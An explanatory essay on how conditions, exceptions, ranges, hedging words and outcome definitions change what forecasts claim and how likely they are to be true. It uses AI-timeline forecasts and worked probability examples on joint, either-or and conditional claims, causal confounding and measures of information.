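# How assumptions and caveats change what a forecast says and how likely it is to be true

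## Forecasts, assumptions and caveats

A forecast is a claim about the future that rules out some outcomes or gives them a lower probability. Almost every forecast depends on other things going as expected, but forecasters differ in how many of these assumptions they state. One economist might predict growth of two percent "barring a war", while another predicts two percent without mentioning war. Their claims differ even though the figure is the same, because if war breaks out and the economy shrinks, only the second economist is clearly wrong. Such differences matter most when a forecast runs years ahead and depends on choices that people have yet to make, as forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually do.

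### What a forecast claims

A possible future is one complete way events could turn out. If a shop tells a customer "your sofa will arrive on Friday", it rules out every possible future in which the sofa comes on another day or never comes. If it instead gives Friday a 90% chance, it rules out nothing but treats the other futures as unlikely. A forecast's informativeness is how much it narrows down the possible futures. "Friday" is more informative than "this month", and "the sofa will either come or not" is completely uninformative.

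The shop's promise assumes that the sofa is in the warehouse, that the van will start and that the drivers will not go on strike. An assumption is a claim the forecast relies on, whether or not the forecaster states it. A workable test is whether the shop would change the date if it learned that the claim was false. It would change the date because of a strike, but not because the customer had repainted her living room. An assumption the forecaster does not state is a hidden assumption. Ordinary promises rely on dozens of these, such as that the road will still be open and the firm will still be solvent, and nobody could list them all.

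Suppose the shop writes instead, "If the drivers do not strike, your sofa will arrive on Friday." The assumption is now a condition, the "if" part of the forecast. This makes the forecast conditional, so it covers only futures in which the drivers do not strike. If they do strike, the forecast is void, meaning that it is not scored as right or wrong. An unconditional forecast covers every possible future. A shop that thinks a strike quite possible can lower its figure to allow for one, and tell the customer that the sofa has an 80% chance of arriving on Friday, with the risk of a strike included.

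A forecaster who does not mention strikes may have included the chance of one in her number, or she may have assumed there would be none. The published sentence can be the same in both cases, and sometimes forecasters have not settled which they meant. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, admitted in August 2026 that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its members had been assuming that they did not. The group decided to forecast from then on what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and it rewrote the documentation to match.

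### Five kinds of caveat

A caveat is any stated limit on a forecast. Forecasters of AI use at least five kinds, which limit a claim in different ways.

A condition is the most explicit kind of caveat. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecast gives no date for the case where governments or companies deliberately slow AI development by a substantial amount.

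A forecast can also state its conditions as a list of exceptions, as in "the sofa will arrive on Friday unless there is a strike, heavy snow or a fault at the factory". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets a prediction by the AI company Anthropic as saying that AI could take over perhaps a quarter or more of the white-collar work that Americans can do remotely, except where companies spend their AI capacity on something else or regulation stands in the way. A list of exceptions is logically equivalent to a set of conditions, but it is easier to lengthen, and a list that ends "or other unforeseen events" has no limit. Redwood Research partly guards against this by specifying that the prediction will have clearly failed if AI is obviously incapable of such work by the start of July 2027.

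Widening a forecast's range also makes it more likely to be true. A delivery promised "between Friday and the following Thursday" is more likely to arrive on time than one promised for "Friday", but the customer has to stay at home for longer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives ranges of dates for when AI will take over a leading company's coding. Kokotajlo's runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Each range leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. Arrival in 2045 would be well outside Kokotajlo's range but inside Lifland's.

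Hedging words also qualify a forecast, but less precisely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi sees a "substantial chance" of superintelligence in 2027, and adds that he puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in that year at under 50%, though not very far under. Without such a number, the reader has to guess. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisits an article in which he had argued for a "significant chance" by 2030 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. One reader might take "significant" to mean 15% and another 60%, and the phrase could not be shown to be wrong whether or not AGI arrived by 2030.

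The last kind restricts what counts as the outcome. A sofa left on the pavement outside may or may not count as "delivered". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Restrictions can make a forecast more or less likely to come true. Leaving out physical work makes a forecast of AGI more likely to come true, and adding a cost limit makes it less likely.

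80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the definition of AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, as both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, so a system could do most remote jobs without meeting it. It also leaves out the ability to pursue long projects or have new scientific insights, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do those jobs.

The choice of outcome can move a forecast's date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models under researchers' direction, cites a survey of AI experts. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that the economy put such machines to work.

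Some forecasters leave the outcome undefined. Lee (2026) discusses an example in the Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"). The last of the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. Benaich grades his own predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without a definition, a grader in 2027 will have to choose the test after seeing the result.

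Most real forecasts combine several kinds of qualification. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, forecast that if recent trends persist, leading language models will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. This forecast includes a condition, a range and two restrictions on the outcome: the tasks must be text-based, and the work need only be of "minimally sufficient quality". A newspaper that shortened this to "AI will do most office tasks by 2030" would report a much bolder forecast.

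### Reliable claims and reliable forecasters

People call both claims and forecasters "reliable", and they mean different things. The reliability of a claim is the chance that what it claims is true. "The sofa will arrive this year" is more reliable than "the sofa will arrive on Friday", whoever is speaking. A forecaster's calibration is the agreement between her stated probabilities and the observed frequencies over many forecasts. If a shop is well calibrated, then out of every hundred deliveries to which it gives a 90% chance of arriving on the day, about ninety do. (Weather forecasters often use "reliability" as their name for calibration, so the word needs watching.)

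A claim can be unreliable even when its source is well calibrated. If a well-calibrated shop gives an order a 10% chance of arriving on Wednesday, a customer who hears this as "it will come on Wednesday" now believes something that is probably false. A shop with no idea how often it runs late can still say "within a year" and almost certainly be right. Forecasters can make each claim more likely to be true by adding caveats, without learning anything more about the future.

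A single outcome is weak evidence about calibration, even when it is surprising. In August 2026 the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models, run on Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. In November Lifland and colleagues estimated the factor at exactly 1.7, based on an estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had put the total speed-up at about two but said that anything from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it, so the unlikely event may not have happened. Even if it did, a single case cannot show whether Kokotajlo's model is calibrated or overconfident, because about one in twenty-five of the events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance will happen. It would still be evidence against the model,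 because a model that predicted faster progress would have given the event a higher chance, and Lifland and colleagues did look for what they had got wrong. Measuring calibration requires dozens of forecasts whose outcomes are known. Graders usually also want a proper scoring rule, which scores probabilities so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

### The basic trade-off

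The promise "your sofa will arrive on Friday" is broken if the sofa is late for any reason, including a strike. If the shop promises Friday delivery only on the condition that there is no strike, a late sofa breaks the promise only when there was no strike. The conditional promise is therefore less likely to be broken, but it is less useful to the customer, who must now judge for herself how likely the drivers are to strike before she decides whether to take Friday off work. In general, a forecast that claims nothing about the futures where its assumptions fail is less likely to be wrong but tells us less. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) made this point about AI forecasts in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

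How much the customer loses depends on what she already knows. If she is secretary of the drivers' union, the conditional promise is all she needs. A government deciding whether to slow AI down is in a similar position. It wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, so a figure that includes the chance of its own intervention is less useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions for a similar reason. They point out that being told an event has a 20% chance is little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

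The trade-off applies when the forecaster makes the assumption a condition. A shop could also write, "The drivers will not strike, and your sofa will arrive on Friday." This states the assumption just as openly but makes it a second claim, so the promise fails if either claim is false.

### Why this matters for transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some forecasters place it, or the milestones leading to it, a long way off. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave 2050 as its median year for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Others, such as Lifland and colleagues, expect the decisive steps within a year or two. If the slower forecasts are right, most of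 them won't be graded for decades.

Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration. Forecasts of nearer events do resolve, sometimes quickly, but people interpret the results differently. Todd scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst along with the general public. Only the heads of AI companies had been mostly too optimistic, and only by a little. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that influential forecasts have greatly overestimated what AI can do. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the work is messier than benchmark tasks and AI manages much shorter stretches of it. One of the forecasts he criticizes is *AI 2027*,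 a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A scenario is a connected account of one possible future that asserts many details together. Part of the disagreement is about what should count as the outcome, and a longer track record would not settle that.

AI forecasts also depend on unusually many conditions. Some concern the technology. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical results, because people who agree about a measurement can still disagree about what it implies. Other conditions are political, and forecasters may be trying to change the conditions they assume. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown but urgently call for one in the same post. If a slowdown happens, their forecast for 2027 will no longer apply and can't be tested.

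Two invented statements illustrate the problem. Let A be "nobody deliberately slows frontier AI development before 2030", where frontier AI means the most advanced systems of the day. Let B be "AI can do all the coding work of a leading AI company by 2030". B is close to the milestone in the August forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, the point where the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Suppose a forecaster thinks A is somewhat more likely than not, and that B is likely if A is true and unlikely otherwise. She might publish "A and B", "if A, then B", or a probability for B given A. In conversation she would probably say "assuming A, B" for any of them.

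## Three ways to attach an assumption to a forecast

The three readings of "assuming A, B" can have probabilities as far apart as 42% and 82%, even when all three are calculated from one forecaster's estimates. Suppose A is "there is no deliberate slowdown before 2030" and B is "AI does all the coding by 2030". The forecaster gives A a 60% chance. She gives B a 70% chance if A is true and a 20% chance if A is false.

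We can picture 100 equally likely futures. In 60 of them nobody slows AI down (A), and in 42 of those 60 AI can do all the coding by 2030 (B). In the other 40 somebody slows AI down, and B happens in only 8 of them. B therefore happens in 50 of the 100 futures, so her unconditional forecast is P(B) = 0.50. The table shows how each reading of "assuming A, B" treats the four kinds of future.

| Kind of future | Number | "A and B" | "Either A fails or B happens" | "B given A" |
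|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, AI does the coding | 42 | true | true | true |
| No slowdown, AI does not | 18 | false | false | false |
| Slowdown, AI does the coding anyway | 8 | false | true | void |
| Slowdown, AI does not | 32 | false | true | void |
| Probability | | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.70 (42 of 60) |

### Joint claims, either-or claims and conditional forecasts

"A and B" is the joint claim that nobody will slow AI down and AI will do the coding. Its probability follows from a rule in Thomas Bayes's 1763 essay. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens. Here that is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A common mistake is to multiply P(A) by P(B), which gives 0.30. That would be right only if a slowdown made no difference to the chance of B.

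If we know only that A has a 60% chance and B a 50% chance, the probability that both happen can be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how A and B are related. *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (2013) derives the lower limit for such cases. Out of 100 equally likely futures, A happens in 60 and B in 50. Those add up to 110, so at least 10 futures must include both. At most 50 can include both, because B happens in only 50.

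"Either A fails or B happens" is much more likely to be true. It is false only in the 18 futures where nobody slows AI down and AI still cannot do the coding, so its probability is 0.82. Logic textbooks call this either-or claim the material conditional and use it as the meaning of "if A, then B". Nearly half of the 82 futures where it is true have a slowdown, which makes it true whether or not AI can do the coding.

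When A is unlikely, the claim "either A is false or B is true" can be almost certain even when A would probably not lead to B. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), a speaker is 90% sure that an employer won't offer Sue a job and thinks there is a 10% chance that she would decline an offer. "Either she gets no offer or she declines it" then has a 91% chance of being true. The article also repeats a joke by the philosopher David Lewis, in which a man points at some safe mushrooms and tells his companion, "You won't eat those and live." She leaves them alone, so his statement is true, but it misled her.

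"B given A" is a conditional forecast. The forecaster sets aside the 40 futures with a slowdown and counts how many of the remaining 60 include B. B happens in 42 of them, so the forecast is 70%. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described this procedure in 1929. Two people arguing about "if p, will q?" add p to what they know for the sake of argument, then judge q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes his remark that if p turns out false, their degrees of belief are "rendered void". It also explains the statistician Bruno de Finetti's comparison with betting. Suppose someone bets that a card will be a king if it is a club. If the card turns out to be a heart, the bet is off.

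*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) puts de Finetti's bet into numbers. On the forecaster's figures, 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if A and B are both true, pays nothing if A is true and B is false, and refunds her 70 cents if A is false. Over the 100 futures, 42 tickets pay a dollar and 40 return 70 cents each, for a total of $70, which is what 100 tickets cost. The price would still be fair if a slowdown were more or less likely, because she neither gains nor loses money on a refund.

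Questions and commands work the same way. Edgington (1986) compares conditional statements with the command "If I'm late, don't stay up". If the speaker comes home early, the listener has neither obeyed nor disobeyed. On Edgington's account, to assert "if A, B" is to assert B under the supposition that A.

The either-or claim and the conditional forecast fail in the same 18 futures. They differ only in how they treat the 40 with a slowdown, which count as successes for the either-or claim and are left out of the conditional forecast. The either-or claim therefore fails in 18 of 100 futures, and the conditional forecast fails in 18 of 60. This is why the either-or claim is never less likely than B given A. The two are equally likely only if A is certain, or if B is certain once A is true. The forecaster will be proved right in 42 futures, proved wrong in 18 and neither in the remaining 40,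 so her chance of being proved right is 42%, not 70%.

In ordinary speech, "if" usually signals the conditional forecast. Someone may think that the Republicans will lose an election and also reject the claim that if they win, they will double income tax. Most people would find her consistent, but under the textbook meaning of "if" she would be contradicting herself, because a Republican defeat would make the rejected claim true. *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens* (Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio, 2017) cites both philosophical arguments and psychological work in favour of the conditional reading. "Assuming" is less clear, since "We are assuming no slowdown, and we expect AI to do all the coding by 2030" could easily be a joint claim.

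### Adding another assumption

Suppose the forecaster also assumes that AI companies' spending on computing stays flat until 2030. Of the 60 futures without a slowdown, spending stays flat in 20, and AI can do the coding in 8 of those. Spending grows in the other 40, and AI can do the coding in 34 of them.

The joint claim now needs all three things to be true, so its probability falls from 0.42 to 0.08. An extra requirement can never make a claim more likely. The either-or claim becomes "somebody slows AI down, spending grows, or AI does the coding". An extra alternative can only raise a claim's probability or leave it unchanged, and here the probability rises from 0.82 to 0.88 because the claim now fails in only 12 futures.

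The probability of B given both assumptions is 8 out of 20, or 0.40, down from 0.70. If she had assumed growing spending instead, it would have risen to 34 out of 40, or 0.85. The joint claim would still have fallen, to 0.34, and the either-or claim would still have risen, to 0.94. *Indicative Conditionals* gives a simpler example of how adding to a condition can make a conditional less likely to be true. A match will very probably light if you strike it, but not if you dip it in water and strike it.

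The original 0.70 is an average of 0.40 and 0.85, with twice as much weight on 0.85 because spending grows in two-thirds of those futures. So whenever adding a condition raises a conditional forecast, adding the opposite condition lowers it. The figure usually goes up as forecasters add conditions because they tend to choose ones that favour the outcome, such as "no war" or "no shortage of chips". A longer list would not raise the figure by itself.

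### How assumptions accumulate

Most forecasts depend on more than two assumptions. If a forecast depends on five, and each has a 90% chance of holding regardless of whether the others do, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten such assumptions, the chance is about 35%. Each assumption looks safe enough on its own to leave unmentioned, but at least one of the ten will probably fail.

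The effect on the forecast again depends on how it is read. Suppose ten independent assumptions have a 35% chance of all holding. A joint claim then has at most a 35% chance of being true, even if the outcome is certain once they all hold. An either-or claim has at least a 65% chance, even if the outcome is impossible. A conditional forecast has a 65% chance of being void, but it could still give the outcome any probability from 0 to 1.

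Assumptions about the future are rarely independent, though. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips, frighten investors and lead governments to restrict AI, making three assumptions fail together. Assumptions that tend to fail together also tend to hold together, so multiplying their separate chances gives too low a figure for the chance that all of them hold. The correct method is to multiply the chance of the first assumption by the chance of each later one given those before it. If the first has a 90% chance and each later one has a 97% chance given those before it, there is an 80% chance that five assumptions all hold and a 68% chance that ten do. Anyone who publishes a multi-step estimate for transformative AI has to get these conditional chances right.

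One assumption can also make another less likely. Heavy investment in AI might alarm the public and make regulation more likely, so the chance that "investment keeps growing" and "governments leave AI alone" are both true could be lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

A result by the logician Ernest Adams gives a minimum probability that a set of assumptions all hold, even when nobody knows how they are related. Adams showed that the improbability of a validly drawn conclusion (one minus its probability) is never more than the sum of its premises' improbabilities. The conclusion that five assumptions all hold follows from the five separate assumptions. If each has a probability of 90%, their improbabilities add up to 50%, so the probability that all five hold is at least 50%. It is also at most 90%, because they cannot all hold more often than any one of them does. For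 ten such assumptions, the range is 0% to 90%. The probability that all the assumptions hold can be zero even when each one is very likely. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, but they cannot all lose.

### Getting back to an unconditional forecast

A reader who wants to know whether AI will do all the coding by 2030, slowdown or no slowdown, has to bring back the futures that the condition left out. B can happen either with A or without it, and never both at once, so the two probabilities add up:

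P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not-A and B)

Applying Bayes's multiplication rule to each part gives

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not-A) × P(B given not-A)

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50.

Forecasters often leave out the probability of B given not-A, as Lifland and colleagues did when they gave no date for the case of a slowdown. Suppose a reader knows only that P(A), the probability of no slowdown, is 0.6 and that P(B given A) is 0.7. If t is the missing probability, then P(B) = 0.42 + 0.4t. P(B) ranges from 0.42 if a slowdown would certainly prevent B (t = 0) to 0.82 if B would certainly happen anyway (t = 1).

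These are the probabilities of the joint claim and the either-or claim. The joint claim is true in none of the 40 slowdown futures, so its probability equals P(B) if B never happens in them, while the either-or claim is true in all 40, so its probability equals P(B) if B always happens in them. Sanfilippo and colleagues give the general rule that if P(A) is x and P(B given A) is y, then P(B) can be anything from xy to xy + 1 − x. When both premises are certain, x and y are both 1, and the rule reduces to inferring "B" from "A" and "if A, then B".

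The gap between the limits is 1 − x, the chance that the assumption fails, whatever the conditional forecast is. If A had a 95% chance, P(B) would have to lie between 0.665 and 0.715, and a reader could treat the 70% as almost unconditional. If A had only a 10% chance, P(B) could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.97. If a forecaster publishes "70% given A" without saying how likely A is, readers can't tell which of these cases they are in.

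A reader can narrow the range by considering how likely B is with a slowdown. If B is no more likely with a slowdown than without one, t is at most 0.7 and P(B) is at most 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70, so the conditional forecast is a ceiling on the unconditional one. This assumption could fail even if a slowdown only delays B. Governments might slow AI down because it was about to take over the coding, and B could then be more likely in futures with a slowdown.

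### Why no single "if" statement will do

In 1976 Lewis proved that there is in general no ordinary statement, true in some futures and false in all the others, whose chance of being true equals the chance of B given A. Such a statement would make conditional forecasts easier to handle. If the chance of B given A were 70%, the statement would have a 70% chance of being true, and a grader in 2030 could mark it right or wrong even if a slowdown had made A false.

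It is easy to construct a statement whose probability equals P(B given A) for a single forecaster on a single day. We can count the statement as true in the 42 futures with A and B, false in the 18 with A but not B, and true in any 28 of the 40 slowdown futures. It is then true in 70 of the 100 futures, the same proportion as 42 out of 60. The difficulty is that its probability also has to match P(B given A) after she learns something new.

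Suppose the probability of some statement S always equals P(B given A), even after she learns something new. If she learned that AI can do all the coding, only the 50 futures with B would be left. B would then be certain whether or not anyone had slowed AI down, so P(B given A) would be 1, and S would have to be true in all 50. If she learned instead that AI cannot do all the coding, P(B given A) would be 0, and S would have to be false in the other 50. S is therefore true in exactly the futures where B is true, so its probability is 50%. But it was supposed to equal P(B given A), which is 70%. The same contradiction appears in every case except those Lewis called trivial, where there are too few distinct possibilities for the argument to apply.

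*Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (Lewis, 1986) addresses two objections. The first is that "AI cannot do the coding" may be too vague to be all that anyone learns. Lewis showed that the contradiction also arises for any finite set of specific pieces of evidence, exactly one of which must be true. The second is that sensible people never become completely certain of their evidence. Lewis showed that the contradiction also arises if they only become somewhat more confident of it.

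He allowed one way around the problem: "if A, then B" might mean something different for each state of belief. That would not help a grader, who needs one fixed statement to check. De Finetti's bet avoids the problem in a similar way. It returns 70 cents after a slowdown because that was this forecaster's price. A forecaster who had said 40% would get 40 cents back.

Philosophers still disagree about how much Lewis proved. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that Lewis's results do not refute the link between "if" and conditional probability, because they rely on too strict a view of what rationality requires. He adds that Lewis later gave up that view in other contexts. Wolfgang Schwarz defends one of Lewis's own proposals, which he argues is incomplete but avoids the contradiction. The dispute is about what "if" means and does not affect the arithmetic.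 A forecaster can still use "either A fails or B happens" as a statement that is always true or false, provided she gives it a probability of 82%, not 70%.

### Observed and imposed conditions

The forecaster's 70% applies to futures in which nobody slows AI down, for whatever reason. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen if it stepped in, or if it made sure that nobody did. The probability in either case can be very different from 70%. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on choosing policies by betting markets, uses the standard notation for this difference. P(B given A) is the chance of B when A is observed, and P(B given do(A)) is the chance of B if someone imposes A.

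The figures in the running example could arise even if a slowdown had no effect. Suppose that investors keep investing heavily in AI in half of the 100 futures. Nobody slows down in these 50, and AI can do the coding in 40 of them. In the other 50, money runs short, and AI can do the coding in only 10. Companies that can no longer afford to race lose little by agreeing to slow down, so they do so in 40 of these 50 futures. Suppose also that the agreement changes nothing, because the shortage of money is already holding them back.

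| | No slowdown | AI does the coding | Slowdown | AI does the coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money plentiful | 50 | 40 | 0 | – |
| Money short | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 42 (70%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |

The totals match the forecaster's figures of 70% without a slowdown and 20% with one. The whole difference comes from money, which affects both the chance of a slowdown and the chance of B. AI would do the coding in 50 of the 100 futures whether the government imposed a slowdown in all of them or prevented one in all of them. A minister who saw the forecaster's figures might wrongly conclude that slowing AI down would cut the chance of B by 50 percentage points.

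A real slowdown would presumably have some effect, so the true imposed figures probably differ from each other instead of both being 50%, but we can't tell by how much from the observed figures. A reader who wants an unconditional forecast needs the observed figures for the P(B) formula, while a government choosing a policy needs the imposed ones.

People who bet on conditional questions face the same problem. The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, discusses a 2022 market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The market put the chance at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and its prices implied 5.4% if NATO did not. Dynomight thinks the difference was probably because the zone itself might lead to clashes and escalation. But declaring one might also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would take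 other dangerous steps. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* works through an invented presidential election in which the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 if someone intervenes to make either candidate win, but differs between the candidates if nobody intervenes.

Sometimes the outcome causes the condition. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty, emissions will be higher in the futures with a treaty, even if the treaty does nothing. Putting the condition earlier than the outcome helps. A forecaster could ask whether AI will do all the coding by 2030 given that nobody slows it down before 2028. Progress in 2029 could not have caused a slowdown before 2028, but a shortage of money in 2027 could still cause both the slowdown and a failure to automate all coding by 2030.

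The most dependable remedy is to choose the condition at random. dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die before a decision. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss makes the decision. Otherwise, bettors get their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. Because only the coin determines the option when the bets stand, the odds reflect what each option would cause. This could work for a company's small decisions, but no government will decide whether to slow AI down by tossing a coin. A forecaster who wants her 70% to guide such a decision has to justify it by explaining how a slowdown would affect money, chips and research, and make clear that she means a slowdown someone imposes.

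## How much a forecast says

Of the three readings of "assuming A, B", the either-or claim is the most likely to be true, at 82%, but a useful forecast must also give people a reason to expect some futures more than others. "AGI will arrive at some time or never" is certain to be true but useless, because it holds in every possible future.

The philosopher Karl Popper made this point about scientific theories in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which appeared in German in 1934. He held that a theory tells us more the more it forbids, and that a claim with more content is for that reason less probable. He later gave a weather forecast as an example. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" has more content than "it will rain on Friday", and it is less likely to be true because either day can spoil it. Popper concluded that scientists cannot be aiming at high probability, since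 they could reach it by saying almost nothing. (The economist Charles Manski has described a related trade-off between the strength of assumptions and the credibility of conclusions.)

An improbable claim is not necessarily a good one. "AGI will arrive at 4.15 pm on 3 March 2029" rules out nearly every other possibility, but nobody has any reason to believe it. Popper wanted bold claims that survive serious attempts to refute them. A forecaster has to publish before her claim is tested, so she must weigh its content against its probability, and it helps if she can measure both.

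### Measuring content in bits

Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed two measures of content in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952). The simpler one is the share of possibilities that a claim rules out, which is one minus its probability. The other takes the logarithm of the probability:

information in bits = −log₂(probability)

A claim carries one bit of information if it halves the possibilities. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagined a census of three people, each either male or female and either young or old, so there are 64 possible results. If all 64 are equally likely, "the first person is female" leaves 32 and carries one bit. A full report of the census carries six bits, because it halves the possibilities six times, from 64 to 1.

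The table applies both measures to the running example, with A for "no deliberate slowdown" and B for "AI does all the coding".

| Claim | Probability | Futures ruled out, of 100 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive at some time or never | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Either A fails or B happens | 0.82 | 18 | 0.29 |
| A | 0.60 | 40 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| A and B | 0.42 | 58 | 1.25 |

The two measures always rank claims in the same order, but they break the joint claim down differently. "A" rules out the 40 futures with a slowdown. The either-or claim rules out the 18 in which nobody slows AI down and AI still cannot do the coding. No future is in both groups, so the two claims together rule out 58, as many as "A and B" does. If the forecaster stops asserting A, the either-or claim is what remains of the joint claim.

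The joint claim "nobody will slow AI down and AI will do the coding" contains 0.74 bits from A (nobody will slow AI down) and 0.51 bits from B (AI will do the coding) given A (−log₂ 0.7). More than half of its information is therefore about politics, which a reader who wanted a forecast of the technology might not notice.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel used logical probabilities, which depend only on the structure of a language. Nobody has logical probabilities for the state of AI in 2030, so the table uses the forecaster's own probabilities. Someone with different probabilities would get different figures. A sceptic who gives B a 10% chance would count it as 3.3 bits, because they would be more surprised if it came true.

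The measure also gives infinitely many bits to a contradiction such as "B will happen and B will not happen", because its probability is zero. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this awkward result and remarked that a contradiction is too informative to be true. Aiming only for information would therefore serve a forecaster as badly as aiming only to be right.

### Narrow and wide estimates

Psychologists have studied how people balance precision against the chance of being right. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) compares John, who promises to be at a meeting at "5:00 pm", with Bill, who promises to be there around "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15. John's mistake seems worse because he gave a more precise time.

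*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports the main experiments, three studies in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the tasks. Participants saw two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and learned that the correct answer was 159. Only the wide estimate included 159, but 90% of participants thought the narrow one was better.

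Yaniv and Foster explain such choices with a model that adds a penalty for error to a penalty for vagueness:

penalty = |t − m| / g + f(g)

Here t is the true answer, m is the middle of the range and g is its width. The first term measures the error relative to the precision the speaker claimed. The second, f(g), is a penalty for vagueness that grows as the range gets wider. The estimate "140 to 150" has a midpoint 14 away from the truth and a width of 10, so its error term is 1.4. For "50 to 300" the error term is 16/250, or about 0.06. Anyone who preferred the narrow estimate must have given the wide one a vagueness penalty at least 1.34 larger. Suppose each doubling of the width adds the same penalty, just as each doubling loses one bit of information when all values are equally likely. Going from 10 to 250 takes about 4.6 doublings, so each would have to add at least 0.29.

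Under the model, a narrow range can score worse than a wide one. The midpoints of "120 to 140" and "130 to 132" are about the same distance from the true value of 159, but the error term is about 1.5 for the first range and 14 for the second.

Participants also had some reason to prefer "140 to 150". Its midpoint was slightly closer to the truth than that of "50 to 300", so it was more useful to anyone who wanted a single number. They knew that the narrow range had only just missed, whereas someone choosing between a narrow and a wide forecast of AGI doesn't know how far off either one will be.

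People who produce estimates also favour narrow ones. In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups. One group chose among scales of different fineness, answering as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and 55% of its ranges contained the right answer. Another gave ranges that were supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the right answer, but only 43% did. The third gave a best guess with a margin of error, and 45% of its ranges contained the right answer. To reach 95%, the typical member of the second group would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. A guess of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States would become zero to 740 million. When Yaniv and Foster demonstrated this in class, students often objected that such estimates would be worthless.

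Even so, when a participant gave a wider range, the error was usually larger, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. Yaniv and Foster suggest that readers take an intuitive range as a sign of how big an error to expect, not as a guarantee that the range contains the truth.

Later experiments have found a similar shortfall. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants gave ranges that should have contained the truth 90% of the time but did so only 30% to 35% of the time. In *Self-selected interval judgments compared to point judgments*, 31 people estimated the weights of boxes with ranges as wide as they liked. Only 290 of their 1,395 ranges contained the true weight, though an illusion about size and weight in the experiment would have made the task harder.

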